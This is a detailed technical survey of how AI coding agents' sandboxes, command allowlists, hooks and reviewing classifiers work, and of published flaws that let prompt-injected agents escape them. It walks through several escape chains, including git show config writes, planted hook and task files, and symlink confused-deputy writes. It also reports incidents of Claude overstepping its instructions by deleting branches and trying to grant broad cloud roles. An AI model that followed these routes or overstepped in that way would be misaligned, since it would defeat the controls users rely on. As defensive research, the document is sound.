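According to Wiesen, whose account is more direct than Vaughan's, the runner runs as the sandbox user and only the setup program needs administrator rights. Vaughan calls the runner an elevated helper. The difference matters because a runner with administrator rights could become a confused deputy if a sandboxed command could send it requests.

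Setup can fail if the user declines the administrator prompt, or if company policy forbids new local accounts, firewall changes or the login rights those accounts need. According to OpenAI, Codex may then switch to the unelevated sandbox, which uses the weaker controls from the first prototype. A company that locks down its laptops can therefore end up with a network block that programs can ignore. OpenAI recommends getting the elevated sandbox working and treats the unelevated one as a fallback.

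### Microsoft's alternative

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, in June. A developer writes a policy for an agent, and MXC selects Windows features to enforce it. One option isolates individual processes, and another runs the agent in a separate session under its own user account. Microsoft released MXC as an early preview and said it was working with OpenAI and others.

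Holmwood (2026) read MXC's source code for *MXC Internals* and found that its process isolation on Windows usually builds on AppContainer, which OpenAI had rejected. MXC gives each container its own SID, which Windows Firewall can match, so MXC can block one container's traffic without creating another user. It also sets file access through a policy supplied with each command, which may partly answer OpenAI's objection that AppContainer suits only narrowly defined apps. But at the time, MXC's developers warned against treating any of its profiles as a security boundary.

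The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* listed only `elevated` and `unelevated` for the Windows sandbox. Commit messages collected in Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026) show that OpenAI added `mxc` on 17 September. Five days later, it added a separate setting, off by default, to use MXC when available. If a user explicitly chooses `mxc`, Codex doesn't fall back to another sandbox when a command fails.

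MXC can't stop commands from connecting directly to services on the same machine, so Codex won't combine it with a managed network policy that forbids such connections.

### What Codex allows by default

On every platform, Codex separates what a command can do from when Codex has to ask. The sandbox mode controls the first and the approval policy controls the second. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation lists three common choices for each:

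- **Sandbox mode:** `read-only` lets Codex inspect files but requires approval for edits and commands. `workspace-write` also allows edits and routine commands in the workspace. `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox.
- **Approval policy:** `untrusted` makes Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set. `on-request` makes it ask when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. `never` turns the prompts off.

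Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control and `read-only` for other folders, presumably because bad edits are harder to undo without version control.

Because the two settings are separate, a user can turn off prompts without turning off the sandbox. With `workspace-write` and `never`, the model has to finish the task inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, by contrast, the mode that skips permission checks also lets blocked commands rerun outside the sandbox by default. Codex also has a `--yolo` flag that turns off both the sandbox and the prompts.

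OpenAI (2026) described in May how its own staff use Codex. The company doesn't let them choose `danger-full-access`, but it makes the whole `~/development` folder writable. People who work across several projects therefore see fewer approval prompts, though a malicious script in one project can probably also change the code in another.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026) says that `.git` stays read-only in the default writable mode. If `.git` is a file pointing to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. It also protects `.agents` and `.codex` when they already exist as folders. Going by that wording, a command might be able to create either folder if it is missing. Claude Code handles this case on Linux with read-only placeholders.

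Codex enforces the limits with Seatbelt on macOS and with bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. The Linux version still used Landlock and seccomp in November 2025, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). One likely advantage of bubblewrap is that it can mount a read-only folder inside a writable one, which is awkward with Landlock because its rules only grant access.

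Local commands have no network access by default. If a user sets `network_access` to true, commands can connect directly to any host unless the user also turns on the `network_proxy` feature, which limits them to domains the user has allowed. The proxy also blocks names that resolve to private addresses, although OpenAI says this check can't completely prevent DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a name after the check.

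Codex's web search doesn't require network access for commands. By default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to get a prompt injection to the model, but OpenAI still advises users not to trust the results.

The cloud version of Codex runs in containers on OpenAI's servers and splits each job into two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install libraries and has access to any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent has no internet access by default. A prompt injection therefore can't make the agent leak those secrets unless setup left a copy behind. A malicious library's installation script could still leak them, because it may run while both the secrets and the network are available.

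By July 2026, OpenAI was testing a replacement for sandbox modes. Its *Permissions* documentation describes profiles that combine file and network rules. A profile can block reading across most of the disk while leaving the workspace and essential system files available. But if any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the old `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally uses the old settings instead of the profile. A user could believe that a profile was hiding their credentials when it wasn't active. Profiles cover only local commands, so MCP servers need separate controls.

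The table compares the defaults in OpenAI's documentation from May and July 2026 with those in Anthropic's from October 2026. The Codex column assumes the usual `workspace-write` mode.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | On | Off until the user enables it |
| Native Windows | Has its own sandbox | No sandbox |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Workspace and temporary folders | Workspace and a temporary folder |
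| What they can read | Almost everything | Almost everything |
| Network | Off | Prompts for each new host |
| If the preferred sandbox is unavailable | Refuses policies it can't enforce, but may use a weaker sandbox on Windows | Runs commands without a sandbox |

The first row probably matters most, because many people never change the defaults. Codex also starts with a stricter network policy, but the simplest setting for relaxing it allows connections to every host. A Claude Code user who has the sandbox on and needs to download a library can approve just that library's server.

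## Approving shell commands by their text

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs. Before running a command, the harness has to decide whether to allow it, whether to ask first and whether to use the sandbox. It usually decides by comparing the command's text with a list of rules. If the rules don't determine the decision, it asks the user or, increasingly, a second model.

According to OpenAI's *Rules* documentation, a Codex rule gives the first words of a command, such as `gh pr view`, and one of three decisions about running it outside the sandbox: allow, prompt or forbid. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. When the model chains plain commands, Codex splits the chain and checks each part, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't also allow the commands chained after it. If a script contains variables, wildcards, redirection or other shell features, Codex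 checks the whole script as a single call to the shell.

An unsplit script won't match a rule that allows one of its parts, which is cautious, but it presumably won't match a rule that forbids one of its parts either. An option placed between `pr` and `view` also stops the rule above from matching. The user may see an extra prompt when an allow rule fails to match, but when a forbid rule fails to match, only Codex's other checks can stop the command.

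Denylists in general have this weakness. The shell removes quotation marks before it runs a command, so the same command can be written in many ways, and a denylist has to cover them all. *GuardFall and ShellSieve* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI used decades-old quoting tricks to get past pattern-based guards in 10 of 11 popular open-source coding agents. Su and Wen's launcher also starts with a text filter, but the kernel still confines any command the filter misses.

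### The same words can do different things

With an allowlist, nobody has to anticipate every bad command, but the listed commands have to be harmless every time they run. The text alone can't guarantee that. For example, `sort` normally prints lines in order, but with one extra option it writes them to a file instead. A list that contains only the word `sort` approves both uses.

Other influences don't appear in the command. Some developers configure Git to show changes through a separate comparison program, which `git diff` then starts instead of printing plain text. In shells that expand aliases, an alias can add options to `ls`. The `PAGER` environment variable can determine which program displays the output of `git log`, and `PATH` determines which program named `git` runs.

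The harness decides whether to allow a command from its text alone, but the command's effect also depends on the files on disk and the environment. An agent can often edit those files, and it can sometimes change the environment through an earlier command in the same shell. Cursor, another coding agent, had a flaw of this type, CVE-2026-22708, reported by Pillar Security. Its allowlist covered separate programs but not shell built-ins, including those that set environment variables. An injected instruction could therefore alter the environment without an approval prompt and change what a later, approved command did.

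### A Git command trusted by name

Codex has a list of commands designated as safe, which it previously ran outside the sandbox without prompting the user for approval. The list included `git show`, which normally displays information about a commit. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, showed that the command could also write to files, including the repository's Git configuration, which can specify programs for Git to run.

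For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a library's documentation. If the model followed it, Codex would change the configuration without asking. The next time the developer viewed their changes in Git, the attacker's program would run with the developer's full permissions. In Fogel's demonstration, Codex did ask before running `curl`, which wasn't on the list.

Fogel, who works for Pillar, reported the flaw on 7 January 2026 through a bug-bounty service. The service's staff couldn't reproduce it at first, because the model refused to follow the injected instruction. Fogel argued that a model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else in Codex would then stop the command. OpenAI confirmed a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and released a fix in version 0.95.0 on 4 February.

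OpenAI's fix made Codex check a command's arguments as well as its name. A Git command no longer counts as safe if it overrides Git's configuration, writes its output to a file or tells Git to start certain outside programs. For `git branch`, which can create and delete branches as well as list them, Codex accepts only a short list of read-only options. For `show`, `log`, `diff` and `status`, it refuses five options and accepts the rest. Those five options form a denylist inside the allowlist, and OpenAI has to extend it whenever someone finds another option that writes files or starts programs.

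The new check covers the command's arguments but not the Git configuration already on disk, so it depends on the sandbox to protect that file. In its default writable mode, Codex does this by making `.git` read-only. The same fix removed `cargo check`, which looks for errors in a Rust project, from the safe list. This is probably because the command can run build scripts supplied by the project, which no rule about arguments would catch.

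In May 2026, OpenAI documented that Git commands with output or configuration-override options needed approval under the `untrusted` policy. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), OpenAI retired that policy in version 0.149.0 on 20 August, and sessions that still specify it now fail at startup. The closest replacement is `on-request`, which probably lets a Git command write a file in the workspace without a prompt, though not in `.git`. Users can add prompt rules for particular commands they want to approve.

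OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025) records an earlier case in which Codex approved a program by name. Versions before 0.9.0 automatically approved the search program ripgrep, even with options that can start other programs. The record dates from July 2025, about six months before Fogel reported the Git flaw.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), Pillar's overview of a series of such findings, argues that a policy should consider the exact command, its arguments, the folder, the configuration and the possible side effects. Pillar sells security software for developers' machines, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but OpenAI's fix supports the point about arguments. A program that reads only the command would have difficulty considering everything on Pillar's list. The operating system doesn't have to predict side effects, because it can refuse each forbidden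 write or connection when the process attempts it.

### A search tool that ran before the checks

Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, has a Secure Mode that restricts network access, prevents writes outside the workspace and runs shell commands in a sandbox. Lisichkin (2026) found in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* that none of these limits applied to the editor's file-search tool. Antigravity treated the search as a built-in tool and ran it before evaluating Secure Mode's restrictions, even though the tool started an ordinary command-line program and passed it the model's search pattern.

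The design treated searches as read-only and search patterns as data. But the search program could interpret a pattern as one of its own options, including one that runs another program on the files it finds. The agent was also free to create files in the workspace. An injected instruction could therefore make a search run an attacker's code with no further action by the user. Lisichkin confirmed this with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off, the strictest settings available.

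Google marked the flaw fixed on 28 February 2026. Lisichkin doesn't describe the change, but he identifies two causes: the tool didn't check what the pattern contained, and it didn't mark where the search program's options ended. Correcting either should prevent this attack, but the tool would still run outside Secure Mode. Lisichkin therefore argues for isolating everything that built-in tools execute, since an attacker may be able to exploit any value that reaches a command line.

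### Asking a model instead of the user

Users approve nearly every prompt, and many write broad rules to avoid more prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. Since Python can run any program, such a rule allows almost anything. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no prompts.

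*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's alternative, auto mode. Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules, except those known to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing all Python commands. Claude can read files, and edit files inside the project, without further review. A second model, called the classifier, reviews everything else, including shell commands.

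The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. Claude therefore can't use explanations to get an action approved, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. If Claude cancels a job by number, the classifier may be unable to determine whether Claude looked the number up or made it up. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does as well as the command line.

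The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second examines it again with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also tested 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and auto mode caught about 83% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%.

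In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission for a forced push, which overwrites the history on the server. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

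Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with human reviewers. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

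The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers normally are. The experiment also didn't measure how many harmless commands each side would have blocked. Even so, the gap is large enough that auto mode probably catches more than a typical user does. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026.

### When the user asks for the harmful action

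A classifier that relies on what the user wants has little evidence of an attack when the attacker's instructions come from the user. This happened in the February 2026 exercise that leaked an employee's cloud credentials, where Anthropic's researcher emailed the employee a ready-to-paste prompt with a request for help like those colleagues routinely send each other.

Claude had to read a file, encode it and send it to a web address. Developers routinely do all three, so rules that match familiar commands would probably have allowed them too. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

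Anthropic has since added rules to auto mode that apply whatever the user asks for. The classifier should now block attempts to send code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This could stop a similar phishing attempt, provided the classifier identifies the file as secret and the destination as external.

### Codex's automatic review

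Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, examines only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, which they usually need because they go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

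According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer is a separate Codex agent. It sees the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, the tool calls and their output, and it can also make read-only checks. This gives it more context than Anthropic's classifier has, but also exposes it to any malicious instructions in the tool output. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the main agent's current turn.

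In synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running remote code or leaking data. In red-teaming, OpenAI still found cases where an attacker could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

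Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two products in July 2026. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access. Auto-review probably accounts for some of the improvement, but it's unclear how much, because full access also removes the sandbox. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

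### Judging what an action is for

A sandbox that lets a command use a Git server can't distinguish a push the user wanted from one they didn't. Codex's Git rules can require approval before a forced push even when the sandbox is off. Anthropic's classifier also checks whether the destination is public or private, because code that may be routine to send to a private team repository may be a leak if sent to a public one.

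Several incidents at Anthropic involved this kind of judgement. Claude once deleted branches on a remote server after misinterpreting an instruction. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. It also tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account when someone asked for read-only access to billing. Auto mode blocked the last two. File and network limits might have allowed all three if the user had already given Claude access to the services involved.

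Routine permission requests are a poor use of a reviewing model. OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox if too many ordinary actions go to review, for example by adding one folder that Codex may write to. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, and the company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

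## Project hooks that ran outside the sandbox

Permission rules and reviewing models check the actions that the model proposes, but a hook's command comes from a settings file. The command may run when a session starts or when the model's turn ends.

Teams use hooks for jobs they don't want to leave to the model's judgement. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) gives the examples of automatic feedback on code that breaks the project's conventions and a block on changes to production files. Claude Code reads project hooks from `.claude/settings.json` in the repository, so everyone who clones the project gets the same hooks. Anyone who can commit to the project can therefore add a command that runs on colleagues' machines. Donenfeld and Vanunu, who work for the security company Check Point, note that reviewers rarely examine such files as closely as code.

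Claude Code's hooks run on the host with the user's full access, so an agent that can edit a hook file can add commands that later run outside the sandbox. It can also delete hooks that act as safeguards, such as one that blocks changes to production files.

### Before the user accepted the folder

When a developer starts Claude Code in a new folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust the files there. Nothing in the folder should be able to run a command until they answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer copies a repository to review a proposed change, and Claude Code runs the repository's hook at startup, before the trust prompt appears.

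Check Point's first report, from July 2025, described a slightly different problem. Its test hook ran as soon as the user accepted the prompt. The prompt's wording at the time suggested that Claude Code would execute files only "with your permission", so a user could reasonably expect to be asked again before any command ran. Claude Code did ask before running ordinary shell commands, but not before running hooks.

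According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), an entry in the company's database of software flaws, all versions before 1.0.87 had this problem. Anthropic's fix was a clearer warning that accepting the folder lets Claude Code execute files without asking again. The hooks ran as before, so the fix depends on users reading the warning and checking the project's settings before they accept.

In the next two flaws Check Point reported, Claude Code did act before the user answered the trust prompt. A repository's settings could approve the repository's own MCP servers, which Claude Code then started while the prompt was still on the screen. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists version 1.0.111 as the fix. The settings could also redirect Claude Code's requests, which included the user's API key, to an attacker's server. The security site BeyondMachines lists version 2.0.65 as the fix. Claude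 Code now makes no requests to Anthropic's service until the user has accepted the folder.

Yaniv Nizry of the code-analysis company Sonar found hooks that ran before the prompt, which is closer to Anthropic's example. Nizry explains in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Claude Code also ran Git commands during startup, and that Git can start other programs named in a project's configuration. Version 2.0.34 stopped running one of these commands before the prompt, but Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five others, at least one of which an attacker could exploit. Anthropic had fixed the hook and Git problems by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71.

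A similar flaw involved Yarn, a package manager. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Claude Code checked which version of Yarn was installed, and that check alone could make Yarn load code from the project.

Removing dangerous commands one at a time left too many others in place. Anthropic's broader fix was to parse or execute a folder's configuration only after the user accepts the folder. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet.

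This remedy works only if the harness can tell which folders the user has trusted without relying on the folders themselves. Claude Code failed to do this twice more in 2026. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes a flaw in which Claude Code read a repository's settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. A repository could suppress the prompt by selecting a mode that skips permission checks.

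From version 2.1.63 until the fix in 2.1.84, a malicious repository could also make Claude Code treat it as part of a folder the user had already trusted. Claude Code used a Git file inside the repository to determine where the repository belonged, but didn't check that the file was accurate. According to OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), the repository's hooks then ran without a prompt, although the attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder.

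### A settings file that didn't exist yet

Waiting for the trust prompt before running hooks doesn't protect against hooks that appear afterwards. A developer may accept a harmless project and then have the agent install a malicious library, whose installation script runs in the sandbox and looks for a hook file it can change.

Claude Code's Linux sandbox protected its settings files by mounting them read-only. But Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber found in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* that it protected `.claude/settings.json` only if the file already existed when the sandbox started. Most projects don't have this file, because Claude Code creates it only when someone configures settings for the project. Its folder was writable, so code in the sandbox could create the file and put a hook in it.

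From then on, the hook ran on the host every time the developer started Claude Code in that folder. Sandboxing the new session wouldn't have stopped it, because hooks run outside the sandbox. The trust prompt wouldn't have stopped it either if the developer had already accepted the folder.

This flaw is CVE-2026-25725. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) lists all versions before 2.1.2 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) lists only versions 2.0.73 to 2.1.1, but it notes that nobody has identified the change that introduced the flaw, so older versions may also be affected. The three researchers, from the security-testing company Cymulate, reported the problem on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic deployed a fix 16 days later.

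Claude Code now puts a read-only placeholder where a protected file is missing. This closes the gap as long as Anthropic's list includes every file that can define a hook, in every place where Claude Code might load one. Covering every place is difficult on Linux, because Anthropic's standalone sandbox runtime, which can confine all of Claude Code, builds its list of protected paths there only once, at launch. The list reliably covers the project's top folder, and the runtime searches subfolders to a limited extent, but it misses any repository that the session creates or copies later. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so the same rules cover new folders.

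Kalendarov and colleagues told Google and OpenAI about similar flaws. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, gave its sandbox write access to the folder that holds the user's settings. A hook planted there would run in every project the user later opened with Gemini CLI, whereas the Claude Code flaw affected one project at a time. Google acknowledged the report in January 2026 but had not released a patch or announced a decision when the researchers published on 7 April.

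Codex's file-editing tool could create a `.codex` folder if one was missing, and settings in that folder can specify a command that Codex runs outside the sandbox after each turn. OpenAI closed the report, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changing those settings required approval. The researchers replied that Codex didn't ask for approval when the folder was missing. They also argued that prompt injection was only a means of exploiting the flaw, which was the sandbox's failure to protect its own configuration. That seems right, since a sandbox exists largely for cases where the model has already followed a bad instruction.

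### Another agent's hook file in Cursor

Cursor accepted hooks written for Claude Code so that teams could keep using their existing ones. It loaded them from `.claude/settings.local.json` in the workspace, a file that Cursor's agent could create from inside its sandbox. When the agent's turn ended, Cursor ran the hook on the host without asking the user, so an attacker didn't have to wait for the developer to restart anything.

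Claude Code's sandbox protected `.claude/settings.local.json` but left `.claude/settings.json` exposed. Cursor's sandbox let its agent write to `.claude/settings.local.json`. A sandbox has to protect configuration files in every format that the surrounding program accepts, including formats borrowed from competitors. Cohen and colleagues suspect that designers tend to secure a product's main configuration folder but assume compatibility features are harmless.

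The researchers demonstrated the flaw in Cursor 2.4.37. NIST's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists all versions before 3.0.0 as affected and gives GitHub's severity score of 8.5 out of 10. According to the entry, the hook could come from a malicious workspace or from a file the agent had created.

Version 3.0.0 fixed the flaw, but neither NIST nor Cohen and colleagues describe how. The researchers suggest asking the user to approve each workspace hook, in a prompt that names the command and the file it came from. This assumes that the user can recognise a bad command. The researchers consider it safer to run hooks under the same sandbox and permission rules as the agent's shell commands, which assumes that hooks cannot escape the sandbox.

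### Task files in Antigravity

Google built Antigravity on VS Code, a widely used editor that can run tasks automatically when someone opens a folder. A task might compile the project or install its libraries. SANS Internet Storm Center compares the feature to macros that run automatically in Microsoft Office. These tasks work the same way as hooks, though they aren't called that. A file in the project supplies a command, and the editor runs it when an event occurs.

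Antigravity's file-writing tools refused to write outside the workspace. Inside it, they blocked writes to `.git` and several sensitive files in `.vscode`, the folder where the editor keeps project settings. But *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7* (Lisichkin, 2026) found that they didn't block writes to the file that defines tasks. An injected instruction could have the agent write a task and change the project's settings so that the task ran without prompting the developer. The next time the developer opened the project, the editor would run the task on the host, outside Secure Mode.

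Google accepted the report as a valid sandbox bypass but downgraded it, saying the flaw was difficult to exploit. Google didn't explain why in the reply that Cohen and colleagues reproduce. It said that another Antigravity escape reported by Pillar would require social engineering, or a user who trusted a repository containing a prompt injection. It probably had the same obstacles in mind here.

According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar responds that trusting a poisoned repository is exactly the everyday risk these agents introduce. Lisichkin adds that the only social engineering needed was a closing message asking the user to restart the editor. Even that message seems optional, since most developers will eventually reopen a project.

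Google is right that the attack needs the model to follow the injected instruction, and Lisichkin doesn't report how often Antigravity's model did. This requirement affects how likely an attack is to succeed, but it's a weaker reason to leave the sandbox open, because the sandbox is meant to limit the damage when the model does follow such an instruction.

Lisichkin doesn't say which versions are affected. The Next Web, citing the technology site Neowin, reports that Google didn't patch either of the two flaws it had downgraded. The quickest fix would be to add the task file's name to the blocklist. Lisichkin objects that Google had already been blocking dangerous files one at a time and had missed this one, so the next automatic feature could make the same attack possible again. An allowlist of places where the agent may write would be safer but would disrupt ordinary work. Lisichkin would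 prefer that the editor not automatically run configuration that an agent wrote, but this assumes the editor can tell the agent's changes from the developer's.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares how five remedies would have worked against these flaws. The last three columns are for a developer who had already trusted the folder and a file that the agent, or code it ran, wrote during the session.

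| Remedy | Hooks before the trust prompt | Missing settings file in Claude Code | Claude-format hooks in Cursor | Task file in Antigravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make existing configuration read-only | No effect | No effect | Works if the file exists and is on the list | Works if the file exists and is on the list |
| Protect missing files too | No effect | Works | Works if the file is on the list | Works if the file is on the list |
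| Wait for the trust prompt before parsing | Works if the user declines | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Ask about each new or changed hook | Works if the user refuses | Works if the user refuses | Works if the user refuses | Works if the user refuses |
| Run hooks inside the sandbox | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Read-only configuration rarely inconveniences developers, because they seldom change these files. But they can't ask the agent to set up a formatting hook or an editor task, and tools that generate new projects may fail if they try to write editor settings.

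Protecting missing files can leave placeholders in the project that the developer didn't create. Kalendarov and colleagues suggest that users create a harmless settings file themselves before a sandboxed session, so that the sandbox has a file to protect. This works even on older versions of Claude Code, but users have to remember to do it in every project.

Waiting for the trust prompt is the least burdensome of the five measures because it requires only one answer per folder. But accepting the prompt also allows the project's hooks to run, so a developer who only wants help reading an unfamiliar project has to inspect its settings first or open it in a container.

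Asking users to approve each changed hook adds prompts, and users already approve about 93% of the ones Claude Code shows them. They might read hook prompts more carefully, since hooks change much less often than shell commands run. But a hook often just starts a script stored in the project, and an agent that can edit the script can change what the hook does without changing the approved command. To prevent this, the harness would have to ask again whenever the script changed, or make the script read-only. Kalendarov and colleagues also propose rejecting any hook configuration created or changed during a sandboxed session. That would avoid the prompt, but developers would also lose legitimate changes made during the session.

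If hooks run inside the sandbox, a planted hook can do no more than the code that planted it. A formatter should work normally because it needs only the project's files. A hook that queries a database or posts a message to a company server will fail until someone adds an exception.

For Claude Code, this means confining the whole program, which Anthropic's runtime can do. In November 2026, however, the runtime was still a beta research preview, and developers had to list the folders and internet domains that Claude Code itself needs. One of those folders is `~/.claude`, which holds the user's settings. Claude Code loads configuration from some paths inside the permitted folders, so Anthropic advises denying writes to those paths. Otherwise, a confined session can leave behind a hook that runs with the developer's full access the next time they start Claude Code without the runtime.

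## Workspace files that host programs trust

A planted hook works because a program outside the sandbox acts on a file that the agent could write. Editors contain many other such programs, including ones that look for Git repositories, detect a project's Python version and save the model's edits. Each can act as a trusted helper, a program outside the sandbox that reads, loads or runs what a sandboxed process has written.

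The July 2026 series by Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security covers seven flaws, most of which depend on a trusted helper. Pillar groups the flaws into four recurring kinds of failure.

| Finding | Product | Recurring failure | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS sandbox profile that allowed anything it didn't list | Antigravity | Incomplete denylist | Google accepted the report but downgraded it |
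| Access to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Powerful local service | Fixed, according to Pillar |
| Altered Python interpreter | Cursor | Workspace files that act as code | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Git metadata under another name | Cursor | Workspace files that act as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| `git show` approved by name | Codex | Trust in a command's name | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty |
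| Hooks in Claude Code's format | Cursor | Workspace files that act as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Task file | Antigravity | Workspace files that act as code | Google accepted the report but downgraded it |

Pillar doesn't say whether the Docker fix covers all three products. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) confirms one for Cursor, in version 3.0.0.

Pillar, which sells security software, chose which findings to publish and doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the series can't show how often sandboxes fail. Claude Code isn't in the series, but it has had flaws of the same kind.

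### A link out of the workspace

Claude Code's editing tools run outside its shell sandbox, and Claude Code is supposed to ask for permission before they write outside the workspace. CVE-2026-39861 was a flaw in how the sandbox and this permission rule interacted.

Creating a symbolic link requires no rights over its target, so a sandboxed command could put a link to the developer's home directory in the workspace. The command couldn't write through the link, because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the real destination, but Claude Code's own process could. According to *CVE-2026-39861* in the US National Vulnerability Database, Claude Code followed such links when it later wrote to a path containing one, and changed files outside the workspace without asking the user.

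Writing outside the workspace without the user's approval required both processes. The sandboxed command had no right to write there, and Claude Code would normally have asked the user for approval first. But the command could choose the destination, and Claude Code, acting as a confused deputy, wrote there with the user's rights. If the destination was a shell start-up file, the attacker's code would later run on the host.

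To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker also had to get instructions into the material the model read. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.64, though NVD doesn't describe the change.

OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) rates the flaw 10.0 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 7.7 on the next. The older score is based on an attack that crosses a security boundary and needs no action from the user. The newer score is based on an attack that needs certain conditions and some user involvement, and that doesn't affect other systems. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that anyone reassessed the flaw as less dangerous.

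OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) describes an earlier flaw, from October 2025, in how Claude Code handled links. Users could set rules forbidding access to a file, but Claude could still reach the file through a link because Claude Code didn't account for links when it checked those rules.

### Why paths are hard to guard

Anthropic's rule from Cowork, to resolve links before checking a path, can be put more exactly. Suppose r(p, t) is the file that path p leads to at time t, and W is the set of files in the workspace. A program that only checks whether p looks like a workspace path learns nothing about r(p, t). It should check that

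r(p, t₁) ∈ W

and only then write to the file.

Banning links that lead outside the workspace would be simpler but would break ordinary projects. For example, a Python virtual environment (the folder that holds one project's interpreter and libraries) often contains a link to an interpreter installed elsewhere.

Cursor resolved paths before writing, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549*, if it couldn't resolve a path, it used the original one and wrote there without asking. Resolution can fail for harmless reasons, such as the target file not existing yet, but an agent could also make it fail on purpose. A safer program would refuse the write or ask the user. To create a new file, it could resolve the parent folder instead.

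GitHub scored this flaw 9.3 out of 10. An agent could use it to overwrite the program that set up Cursor's sandbox, so that later commands ran without one. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548* describes another flaw with the same score and the same possible consequence. Cursor's sandbox let each command write to its working directory, but the agent could choose that directory and so, in effect, choose W. Even a perfect check would then have approved the wrong files. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0.

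Even a correct check leaves a gap, because the program checks the path at time t₁ and opens the file slightly later, at t₂. The check protects the user only if

r(p, t₁) = r(p, t₂).

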